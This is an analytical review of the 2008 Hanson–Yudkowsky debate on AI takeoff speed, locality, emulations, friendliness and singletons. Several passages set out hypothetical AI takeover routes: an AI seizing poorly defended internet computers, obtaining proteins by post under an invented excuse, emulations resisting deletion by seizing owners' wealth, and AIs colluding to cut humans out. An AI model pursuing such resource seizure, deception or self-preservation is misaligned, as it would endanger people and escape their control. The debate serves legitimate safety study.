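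Other work uses different equations to find the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model that includes delays between research and deployment. In this model, improvement amplifies itself once the whole research system crosses a stability boundary, which isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence. Ord questions whether to use simple powers at all. If dA/dt = A log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The standard equation excludes this possibility by assumption.

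None of these numbers fully captures what interested Yudkowsky most. He had said that faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds do not scale in the same way. A chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in 95. Most of the recent models treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some larger number of copies of a less capable one. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely stay on topic, would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the number of copies from capability. In its model, better technology lets each computer run more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the second effect is strong, r could understate the feedback. If it is weak, a vast workforce of AIs doing research could spend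 its time waiting for a few people.

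## Locality: whether one system could pull ahead of all others

The equations of self-improvement describe how fast a feedback loop runs but not how many projects share it. The whole field can speed up together if AI developers all use one another's discoveries, but a developer that improves mostly by its own efforts may leave the others behind. In "Wrapping Up", a late post in the exchange, Hanson called locality the "real sticking point". He and Yudkowsky made opposite predictions about it, although a misunderstanding over the word "info" made them seem further apart than they were.

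### Content and architecture

Hanson divided the features of a system into *content* and *architecture*. Content is the many small, modular features, which people can add or replace one at a time. Architecture is the few features that matter most and are least modular, so changing one means changing much else. In a chess program, a library of opening moves is content, while the method of searching through possible moves is architecture.

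Suppose that AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and that developers follow common standards and share what they gather. A strong feedback loop might then make the AI sector grow extremely fast, but the loop would not be local, because every developer would draw on the same pool and none could easily get far ahead.

A single project could break away if architecture mattered much more and the project found a series of powerful insights into it. Hanson imagined twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was still far too little. As a rough comparison, the world economy produced about $60 trillion in 2008, sixty million times the budget of a project that spends $1 million a year. After a million-fold gain, the project would match only a sixtieth of the world's output. It would need about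 26 doublings to match all of it.

The comparison is crude, because an AI might gain the upper hand long before it matched the world's output, and six more insights is a small addition to twenty. Secrecy matters at least as much as the number of insights. If rivals copy ten of the twenty, the project is about a thousand times as effective as they are, but only four times as effective if they copy eighteen.

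Hanson doubted that such a series of insights existed. In "Is the City-ularity Near?", he pointed out that land in New York is worth trillions of dollars mainly because of how the city is organized, which nobody understands deeply. Yet nobody worries that a theorist will discover the secret of cities, build a vastly better one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. The comparison is weaker for software in one respect, because a developer can test changes on a copy of a program, which nobody can do with New York.

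Yudkowsky expected insights to play a much larger role. Programmers who understood something important about intelligence might suddenly gain a large advantage over those who didn't. The AI would make a further jump once it could do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. It could then find its own architectural insights, and he expected the real takeoff to begin at that point.

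### What decides the size of a lead

On 16 November, before either man had made an opening statement, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. He began with ordinary firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones. (Yudkowsky found the post's title, "Friendliness Factors", needlessly confusing and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff".)

Leads grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms need one another's products, when information leaks, or when everyone builds to the same standards. Firms can also limit what they lose by falling behind if they own shares in each other.

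More competitors can shrink the winner's lead over its closest rival while widening its lead over the average firm. Suppose each firm's product gets a random score between 0 and 100. With three firms, the best will on average score 75 and the second best 50. With nine, the best will average 90 and the second best 80. The winner's lead over its closest rival falls from 25 points to 10, while its lead over the average firm rises from 25 to 40.

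After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more. He thought competitors with very different designs would vary more in how well they did. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Hanson adopted many of the suggestions but was not sure he understood recursivity. He also did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. The two agreed on what determines a lead but disagreed on how the factors would apply to AI.

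| Factor | Effect on the lead | Hanson's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality depends on a few choices | widens | most gains come from many small improvements | a few insights bring large gains |
| Earlier wins help later ones | widens | no more than for human teams | much more, because the AI improves itself |
| Information leaks | narrows | rivals soon copy what works | different designs make copying hard |
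| Shared standards | narrows | commercial developers converge on them | AI projects have little in common |
| Dependence on others | narrows | every producer needs the rest of the economy | an AI can do more and more for itself |

Hanson also thought history gave some grounds for optimism. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads than the first form of life, and he thought this was mainly because information had become "much leakier".

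Leaks do not give rivals access to resources that only one competitor can hold. Two AIs can use the same good design, but if one takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, it can keep the other out. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then seizes or rents ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes its work only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement also benefits from the extra computing power. The AI gains this advantage without any new insight into intelligence. But it has to act before a rival or the computers' owners stop it, so the example also assumes that the first AI able to do this has a head start or escapes notice.

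### The lesson of Eurisko

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko followed rules of thumb and could apply them to the rules themselves. For example, it went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion at Traveller, a war game in which it designed fleets of spaceships, without ever having played a human. But its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, and it eventually stopped improving even though Lenat pruned its rules.

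Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked the insight that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He therefore started Cyc, expecting its store of hand-typed facts to grow until the system could ask questions, read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky remarked in passing that Lenat was wasting his life on it.

Hanson defended Lenat on 1 December in "I Heart Cyc". He wrote that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving AI so far should take seriously Lenat's conclusion that architecture was overrated. If Lenat was right, a sudden takeoff caused by better architecture was less plausible. Hanson admitted that Cyc still held only a small part of what people know, which gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

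Yudkowsky thought almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word inside a program with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would play just as well, because its moves do not depend on what its programmers call a bishop. In Cyc, nothing would connect the scrambled symbols for "Paris" and "France" with the actual places. Hanson replied that the test was a poor one for this kind of knowledge, because scrambling every word a person hears or speaks would also destroy their ability to hold a conversation.

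Yudkowsky then argued that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Since a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, he saw no reason to think Cyc understood the sentence either. Hanson answered that computers can do many things chimpanzees cannot, and that nobody knew which weak ability would best lead to stronger ones.

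Yudkowsky had the better of the argument about Cyc, because entering a sentence into a database does not give the machine the concepts in it. But a capable AI might still need an enormous amount of content that no one can type in by hand, and developers might be able to share that content.

### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it difficult to share improvements. He first described the future he thought Hanson had in mind, warning that he might have it wrong. In that future, a large population of specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, none of them can do everything a person can, and they improve together with the human economy around them. Hanson expected emulations to come first, but he did think AIs would share improvements.

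Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could be so specialized. A program can beat people at chess using methods unlike theirs, but it would need most of the abilities of a whole mind to do biological research as a person does. He compared Hanson's picture to a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

His main argument was that AIs could not easily trade what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Their thoughts are then in effect in different languages, even if the AIs run the same code. They could look at the same apple and work out which of their concepts correspond, but they would have to build a common language this way before they could exchange much. Different architectures would make this harder still. He thought programmers would usually find it easier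 to give a new AI some raw examples and let it learn everything for itself.

AI research in 2008 seemed to support this. Researchers could obtain databases of chess games or other examples, but they could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI's own code would be equally hard to pass on, because changing your own program is easier than selling the change to someone whose program works differently. The gains would therefore tend to stay with the system that made them.

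Hanson replied on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins" that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong people. The researchers at conferences on general AI had incompatible designs because they were visionaries, he argued, while commercial developers had strong reasons to make their products work together. Lenat had similarly complained that academics preferred writing papers to building on each other's systems. Hanson also argued that new technologies usually appear in a confusing variety of forms and then settle into one that later seems obvious, and that people who stick with unusual standards tend to end up on the margins.

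Both arguments extrapolate from how people were developing AI in 2008. Yudkowsky assumed that AI development would stay varied until a takeoff, and Hanson assumed that AI would first mature like other industries. A lack of trade in knowledge between AI systems is also ambiguous evidence. A commenter in the later discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* suggested that language models seldom share knowledge partly because they learn from such similar text that they would gain little from sharing.

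Both men's positions contain some internal tension. Yudkowsky expected large insights to matter most, but a large insight is often short and general, which makes it the easiest kind of improvement to sell or steal. He accepted that major insights might be well worth selling, but argued that an AI able to understand one and rebuild itself accordingly could already do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then. Hanson expected content to matter most, but content is easy to share only if its owners are willing. His own example, Cyc, had drawn complaints for keeping its work private.

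Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might create a mind that performs many tasks well but cannot improve itself, and then push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than a takeoff, but his analysis did not rule it out. He thought it did rule out the same process continuing well beyond the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion, so he had named an outcome that would count against him.

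### Two meanings of "info"

Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of that. In the comments, which they reprint in their ebook, they then discovered that they had been talking about different things.

Hanson answered that a baby has raw data and a good architecture, but that its genes also supply a lot of "info" about which patterns to expect and attend to. He added that parents direct its attention to useful patterns and tell it a great deal. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that it would have less built in. It would begin mostly with *priors*, the expectations a learner has before it sees any evidence. Programmers would build these into how the system works instead of writing them as statements.

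Hanson used "info" to mean anything in an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, and he agreed that well-chosen priors were the most important kind. He suspected that people took the word to mean stored facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". In his sense, a baby who knows no facts still has a lot of info, as does an AI with an empty database.

The misunderstanding made Hanson seem to be defending typing in facts, the part of Cyc that Yudkowsky found absurd. It also made Yudkowsky seem to believe that an AI could start with almost nothing. Even after clearing it up, they disagreed about how much a new mind must get from others. Yudkowsky said that one could not leave out Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Hanson was happy to include it but doubted it would take the AI very far, because the AI would also have to "inherit big chunks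 of the vast human content heritage".

This part of the dispute is substantive and would remain without the word "info". It concerns how much of an AI's ability comes from work that others have done, and whether its rivals can get the same benefit. Even if every project can read the same library, one that learns from it a thousand times faster can still pull ahead.

### What humans did to chimpanzees

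Yudkowsky's main precedent for a local takeoff was the human species. In "Surprised by Brains", from 23 November, two observers who know about evolution but have never seen intelligence argue about what early humans might do. The sceptic asks why only humans should take off, when chimpanzees share 95% of their genes and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. In economic terms, chimpanzees also seem to have a place in this trade, since even a trader who is worse at everything can gain from specializing in what it does least badly. The believer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

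The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Yudkowsky thought this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when the last gear goes in. An AI might cross such a threshold after a few final changes to its design.

He gave two reasons for caution. The few million years since the two species separated was long enough for many changes, so perhaps no single one was decisive. The important change might also have been in motivation. If early humans pulled ahead because they became more curious, programmers could make an AI curious from the start, and its progress would then have no such jump.

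Yudkowsky also claimed that evolution had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky could publish the finding if he could support it with more analysis. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains were four times the size of ape brains, nowhere near a thousand times. He added that turning an ape brain into a human one had not taken a thousand times as much selection pressure as producing the ape brain, and that this was enough for his purpose. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

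Hanson also explained the enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees differently, attributing most of it to chimpanzees' inability to copy early humans' key brain innovations. Those innovations were genetic, so they could spread only as humans themselves spread. Later human innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limited the lead of whoever had them first.

Yudkowsky replied that improvements to an AI would be much more like changes to genes than like new tools. A person cannot install a better algorithm in the cortex or make neurons fire faster. Hanson answered that this was the key point, and that he had been waiting for a clear argument on it. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others in a society with several AIs.

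The chimpanzee example supports the claim that one kind of mind can leave another behind when the second cannot copy the first. It does not settle that question, though, because a whole species pulled ahead rather than a single human or tribe. Yudkowsky's conclusion about locality also requires assuming that AIs will be as unable to copy one another as chimpanzees were to copy humans. He meant his argument about incompatible designs to justify that assumption.

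### Emulation as a test case

Brain emulations, or ems, are a useful test of locality because they remove most of the argument about architecture. Every em has a human architecture, which its makers copy without fully understanding. If one em project could still take over, locality would not depend on deep insights into intelligence.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson argued that exclusive rights to a brain emulation that cost less than human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But nobody would spend a trillion on a project with a 1% chance of success, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try, since a 1% chance of $5 trillion, for example, is worth $50 billion.

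Hanson expected most of these projects to fail within a decade and others to learn from their mistakes. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into its competitors. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its ems cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. The first team to make a working em might not be the first to sell one, and a third team might be the first to cut costs sharply. The winner could become fantastically rich, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not see how this would lead to a takeover.

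Whether one group could pull ahead depends partly on which technology arrives last. Hanson wrote on 29 November that if brain scanning and modelling were ready before computers became cheap, ems would displace human workers gradually as costs fell. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already cheap, the group that made it could suddenly become enormously rich. James Miller's guest post described something closer to the gradual case. He imagined a group spending $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, to run an em that thinks at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then expect cheap ems years before they arrived.

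Carl Shulman argued in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that a small lead might be enough. Once an em costs less to run than a skilled worker's wages, the leading project can use ems as its own researchers. Shulman let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving ems, *h* the project's stock of computers, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of computing can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

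ds/dt = h × e(s),

because more knowledge makes ems more efficient and therefore more numerous.

The argument depends on how large h is at the start. Suppose 5,000 people took two years to double the efficiency of ems, which is 10,000 researcher-years of work. If a government gives the project enough computers to run ten million ems at human speed, the ems can do that much work in a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Even if the next doubling takes ten times as much work, twenty million ems will finish it in less than two days.

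These figures are upper limits, because ten million researchers cannot divide every problem neatly among themselves and some experiments take time. Shulman also wrote that steady doubling would require a different function e for each level of h, but that is true only if the doubling time has to stay the same. When e is proportional to s, growth is exponential for any h, and with ten times as many computers each doubling takes a tenth as long.

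Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and would rent for $100,000. A firm that uses it in its own laboratory gives up $100,000 in rent, which is what a rival would pay for the same help. The firm has become richer, but its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would join into giant cooperatives, but conglomerates usually do better when they split up. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

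The argument about rent is sound if the leader rents out its ems. If it keeps them all, rivals have to hire people, who cost more and are in short supply. Shulman thought the leader would keep them, since selling ems early would risk revealing a design worth far more as a secret. It could instead raise money by selling books, music or computer games that its ems had made. Hanson expected the revenue from selling ems to be irresistible and leaks to be common. The disagreement therefore depends on how long a project could keep its design secret while forgoing that revenue, which economic theory alone cannot settle.

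Shulman also argued that ems would make unusually loyal teams. A project could scan a few carefully chosen people, make millions of copies who at first shared the same aims, and regularly use earlier saved versions to replace any that changed. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. He also thought that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal.

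Shulman used this against Hanson's own scenario in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". Competition would keep most ems close to subsistence, and a better-trained em could make millions of others obsolete at once. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice who know one computer language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, take their jobs, and the Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on. If the Alices resist deletion, they may seize the wealth of the humans who own the computers. If they accept it peacefully, somebody must have very effective ways of controlling ems, and a project with such control could also use its ems to take over the world.

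Hanson replied that there were less extreme options. Owners could introduce better ems gradually, avoid keeping many similar copies in one place, or promise obsolete ems a cheap retirement at slow speed in a virtual world. He added that people in many poor societies had accepted early death and great inequality without a totalitarian government. He did not know which method would work best but was confident that something would.

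Shulman agreed that such methods could support several kinds of society, including Hanson's. He asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these methods to take control, and why the chance should be below 1%. Hanson gave no number. He answered that repossessing computers and checking an em's work history were far from creating a world dictatorship, and that Shulman needed to explain the model behind the fear. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to set it out.

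Shulman showed that an em takeover does not require a brilliant new architecture, so Hanson's doubts about architectural insights are not enough to rule out every local takeover. Shulman did not show that an em takeover was likely.

### Doing without the rest of the world

Hanson's broader objection was that people overestimate how self-sufficient future systems will be. In "Dreams of Autarky", which reprints parts of an essay he wrote in 1999, he linked this tendency to our past in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Modern groups are rich because they depend on strangers. For one small group to take over, its field would have to advance without help from other fields, and those advances alone would have to give the group power over everything else. He thought both conditions unlikely.

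Yudkowsky used molecular nanotechnology to explain why the conditions might one day hold. A software company depends on others for its chips and electricity, and it cannot improve what it buys from them. A factory that could build almost anything from common atoms, including solar cells and more factories, would need few suppliers. Yudkowsky was still willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually. Machines might make 50%, then 90%, then 99% of their own parts, while other countries made similar progress. Designing and debugging useful products would still take many people.

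He thought the danger would increase sharply if ems or AIs could also do the design work. At ten thousand times human speed, they would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, so a lead of one hour could be decisive. He accepted that this depended on powerful computers arriving before the first ems. If the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed, a short lead would give no special advantage.

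Hanson answered in "Whither Manufacturing?" that even fully automated production need not be local. For bulk materials, equipment cost rises roughly with the two-thirds power of output, so a plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, halving the equipment cost per unit. Transport costs and the need for variety favour smaller plants, and nobody knew how the balance would change. This mattered for AI because the less local manufacturing was, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed unnoticed.

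Yudkowsky thought a clever AI could order a few proteins by post and invent a good excuse for doing so. Hanson remarked that this assumed a great deal of intelligence in a week-old machine, which would have to turn those proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. By then they disagreed mainly about whether intelligence can replace nearly everything else an economy provides.

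### AIs that keep pace with each other

Yudkowsky also argued that people might be no safer if Hanson was right about sharing. Even if AIs exchanged so many discoveries that none could get far ahead of the others, they could not pass most of those discoveries on to biological humans, whose neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and whose brains were never designed for upgrades. Even ems would find it hard to use the improvements, because nobody wrote the brain's "code" to be readable. He compared humans in this economy to a country that cannot adopt any new technology or receive investment.

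Ordinary trade with AIs might not save people. An AI running at ten thousand times human speed would lose more than a year of its own time if it spent an hour explaining a problem to a person, and it would then get a slower and probably worse answer. Yudkowsky thought the AIs might reach a compromise among themselves, take off together and use up the living world without regard for people.

This weakens the link between locality and safety, but not Hanson's argument that one project is unlikely to outgrow all the rest. Hanson did not expect most people to keep up with ems as workers either. In his scenario, they would live on what they owned, and a fast-growing economy could make even a small share of it very valuable. Keeping that share would depend on much faster and more numerous minds continuing to respect human property.

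## Friendliness, war and rule: words that carried a judgement

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether faster minds would go on respecting human property, they were making predictions, but they often used words that carry praise or blame, such as "friendly", "total war" and "God". In a comment they later reprinted, Yudkowsky noted that Hanson called an AI's takeoff "total war" and its result a "God" that would "rule" humanity. He wrote that the two of them either pictured the process very differently or had very different moral reactions to it, and he suspected that this difference was much of the argument's "real fuel".

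### Two senses of "friendly"

On 15 November 2008, before the opening statements, Hanson asked whether the world should have worried about how "friendly" Engelbart's team was. The next day, in "Friendliness Factors", he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's *terminal values*, the goals it pursues for their own sake, and for how it finally behaves. In his sense, a mind could be more powerful than any other and still be Friendly, provided it did not kill people or order them about. He added that if Hanson had thought otherwise, that showed "very little familiarity with my positions". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that one competitor's dominance was a reason to worry about its friendliness.

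The ambiguity came up again on 5 December in "Friendly Projects vs. Products". Hanson began with the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who control nations by lending to them. A banker whose nation is under threat can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it. Hanson suggested that rival AI projects could likewise own shares in one another instead of fighting. He then distinguished *project friendliness*, how the winners of a race treat the losers, from *product friendliness*, whether the new creatures cooperate with their makers or rebel. He said he had been unsure which was the main concern. Yudkowsky chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

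Even then, the two did not mean quite the same thing by "friendly". An AI that faithfully served the dictator who built it would be friendly by Hanson's definition but not by Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky wanted an AI's values to be good for humanity. Hanson pointed out that developers have strong reasons to prevent a rebellion. They may have much less reason to stop an AI from harming other people on their orders.

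Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about safety regardless of what "friendliness" means. Hanson thought the main danger came from overconfident project leaders. He thought that if every project took the problem seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would have to keep the right values through perhaps a billion successive changes to itself, and that tests on a weak AI don't match the conditions a strong one will face. He thought the problem needed new mathematics. Hanson asked why tests on AIs passing slowly through near-human intelligence would reveal nothing useful about what they would want later.

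### What Hanson meant by total war

The phrase "total war" came from an argument in the comments on "Emulations Go Foom". Hanson had written that self-interest would discourage a dominant nation from wanton destruction, as it always had. Carl Shulman answered that self-interest restrains the strong largely because they can trade with the weak or tax them, and that this reason disappears once human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Hanson said such comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and wrote a parody in which each side must refuse any concession because the other is plotting its annihilation. He said war was rare and becoming rarer. James Miller replied that it was rare mostly because it was unprofitable. Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, because otherwise everyone would have to trust whoever was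 winning the race.

In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, Hanson argued that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest, and any contest as a total war. People who think they are in a total war believe the other side wants complete victory and every gain for one side is a loss for the other. They therefore refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent or luxury, and put everything into winning. Hanson thought a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it is in one, and asked people not to start one through careless talk.

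Yudkowsky said he would never have chosen such a combative phrase. His own term was "winner-take-all", meaning a technology that tends to give one party the option of taking control, whether or not it does so and whether or not anybody fights. He also thought distrust creates this situation only under certain conditions. If technology improves smoothly enough, nobody gets far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. If progress is steeper, a leader can pull away when projects hoard their discoveries but not when they share them, so distrust can bring about what people fear. But there may also be "upward cliffs", where a single discovery lets one project take over even though everyone has shared everything until then. Yudkowsky thought sharing could probably prevent a takeover through nanotechnology, but not one by an AI.

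Hanson replied that when everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or starves them. This assumes the winner would do one or the other. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI with no concern for people would kill the losers. In his example, such an AI could gain 10 units by trading or 1,000 by taking over the universe, and he expected it to take over. But he thought other possible minds, given the same chance to take over, would harm nobody.

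In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply of 30 November, "Singletons Rule OK", Hanson applied the phrase to Yudkowsky's own project, writing that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounded like "a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky answered Hanson's definition point by point. He found surrender to the world unacceptable, but he didn't think all dealings with it were zero-sum, since he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He was also in favour of dissent and luxury. He added that anyone fighting a total war should at some point stab somebody in the throat.

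Yudkowsky was right by the definition of 29 November. Hanson had first described how people fighting a total war think, but he was now describing how a plan looks to the people it threatens. He compared it to a human stepping on an ant, which the ant might call total war even if the human was hardly trying. This part of the dispute was about wording, and Hanson said he was not very interested in which English words fitted best.

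His practical warning still applies when the words are changed. Even if no AI can easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so could provoke a serious conflict, because people react to what they think the project can do. Neither a benevolent plan nor smooth technological progress removes that danger.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", meaning what he would do if winner-take-all technology turned out to be real. Hanson said that in a total war he would fight so that he, or those who most shared his values, would win. Yudkowsky thought this was not a retreat, and that Hanson would look for a way to avoid the war. Hanson then said that, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

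### Singletons and being ruled

Hanson and Yudkowsky also used "singleton" differently. Yudkowsky took the term from Nick Bostrom and applied it to any world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Such a singleton could be an AI with nanotechnology that nobody else has, a world government with its own army, or a kind of operating system for the galaxy that the inhabitants could change by an 80% vote. Hanson defined the term on 5 December as "a single integrated power choosing the future of everything". A world authority that banned slavery and did nothing else would be a singleton in Yudkowsky's sense but hardly in Hanson's.

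Yudkowsky found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that independent powers would waste much of their wealth on defence and race one another to strip the unclaimed resources of space, and that nobody could stop a sadist in a remote star system from torturing enormous numbers of captive minds. Hanson had analysed the race for resources in a 1998 paper. If no AI could rise fast enough to prevent this future, Yudkowsky wanted emulated people to set up a constitution under majority control. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

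On 9 December Hanson described the AI that Yudkowsky hoped for as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied two days later that programmers, himself included, should not give an AI their own ideals. The AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, then rewrite itself to act on whatever had the most coherent support. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. His personal guess at a good result was an AI that set up a world with better rules, faded into the background like the laws of nature, and vanished when nobody needed it.

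Hanson replied that a programmer who has an AI carry out the result of a procedure has still chosen the procedure. He compared this to a man's love, which is the man's own whether he loves Suzy or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. Many people, he said, would see an attempt to put them under such a procedure as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. He said that by Hanson's reasoning, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

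The pie example shows why neither man persuaded the other. A person who cuts the pie into equal shares divides it fairly, but the others at the table may still ask who gave him the right to divide it. Without the words "God" and "rule", the question is whether a few people may decide everyone's future without asking them, if they use a fair procedure. Coherent extrapolated volition cannot answer this, because it relies on what people would want after reflection, and they might refuse if asked now.

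In "Not Taking Over the World", on 15 December, Yudkowsky answered the accusation by asking what Hanson could do with unlimited power that would not count as taking over the world. Doing nothing, he argued, would also be a choice, because it would leave the sick to stay sick. Hanson imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If no deal was possible and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever was about to seize it, he would grab it, and accept that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. Once he had it, he would think very carefully and ask for advice.

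Yudkowsky pointed out that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson had no plan to offer, but said he was not dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's plans and approved of his working on them. He objected that people who overestimated the chance of such a scenario would neglect more likely ones, so much of what had looked like moral opposition was a disagreement about probability.

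They did react differently to changing values. Hanson expected values to keep changing as minds competed, and gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them live on. He did not find this terrible, and said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. Yudkowsky asked which things Hanson considered good would exist in such a future if almost nobody in it valued them for their own sake. If none would, he thought people should take almost any risk to prevent that future.

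### Whether property rights would protect people

These words reflected a factual disagreement about how very capable agents would treat people who had little to offer them. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson argued that millions of strangers cooperate because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they want, and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. He did not think the feelings that hold small groups together could explain cooperation on that scale. Ems and AIs would need similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, he argued, and robbing or killing humans would weaken the rules that protected each of them from the others. He also wanted AI developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations did, as he thought owners of pit bulls should.

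Yudkowsky thought these institutions depend heavily on honour and group morality, which people evolved to feel. Without such restraint, he said, police would shoot travellers and loot their corpses unless they expected more from bribes. AIs that placed no value on human life could easily agree among themselves to cut "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system.

Hanson took this to mean that selfish creatures could not sustain an economy, and replied that economists understood well how they could, with somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky said he had meant selfish beings whose attention was as limited as a human's. He expected AIs that could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code to cooperate extremely well, which was why he feared them even if no single AI pulled ahead.

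Once they had cleared that up, both men accepted that selfish AIs could cooperate, but they disagreed about whether that cooperation would include people. Hanson had suggested that AIs might let others inspect their minds to prove that they would keep a promise. That ability would make it easier for AIs to exclude people, as Yudkowsky expected, because they could assure one another that only humans would lose their rights.

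The historical evidence for Hanson's side is mixed. Large economies run on enforced property rights, but Shulman pointed out that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved seizing the wealth of an unusually prosperous minority and murdering its members. Hanson himself thought that nobody would enforce rules granting most future income to a few "ancients", but that smaller claims, such as those to land or sunlight, would probably survive because they helped to keep the peace. Yudkowsky asked him to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would throw out the unfair rules. The question matters for the smaller claims too, because if AIs can discard rights they find too burdensome, human safety depends on how much of a burden they will accept.

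A numerical example illustrates the appeal to risk aversion. Suppose a hundred groups each hold 1% of the solar system's resources, and one of them considers a war that would leave it with either everything or 0.01%. If the group values resources in proportion to how much it has, the war is worth fighting when the chance of victory is above about 1%. If it values them logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same, a hundredfold gain balances a hundredfold loss, and the chance must be above 50%.

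In "Evolved Desires", Hanson argued that selection favours the logarithmic attitude because a lineage's long-term success is the product of its results in many periods, so a single wipeout reduces it to zero. Shulman replied that reachable resources are finite, so creatures that simply wanted the largest total would tend to win. Yudkowsky accepted the logarithmic rule for long series of independent choices, but did not accept that evolution would make creatures value resources that way for their own sake. Neither attitude restrains an AI that is certain to win.

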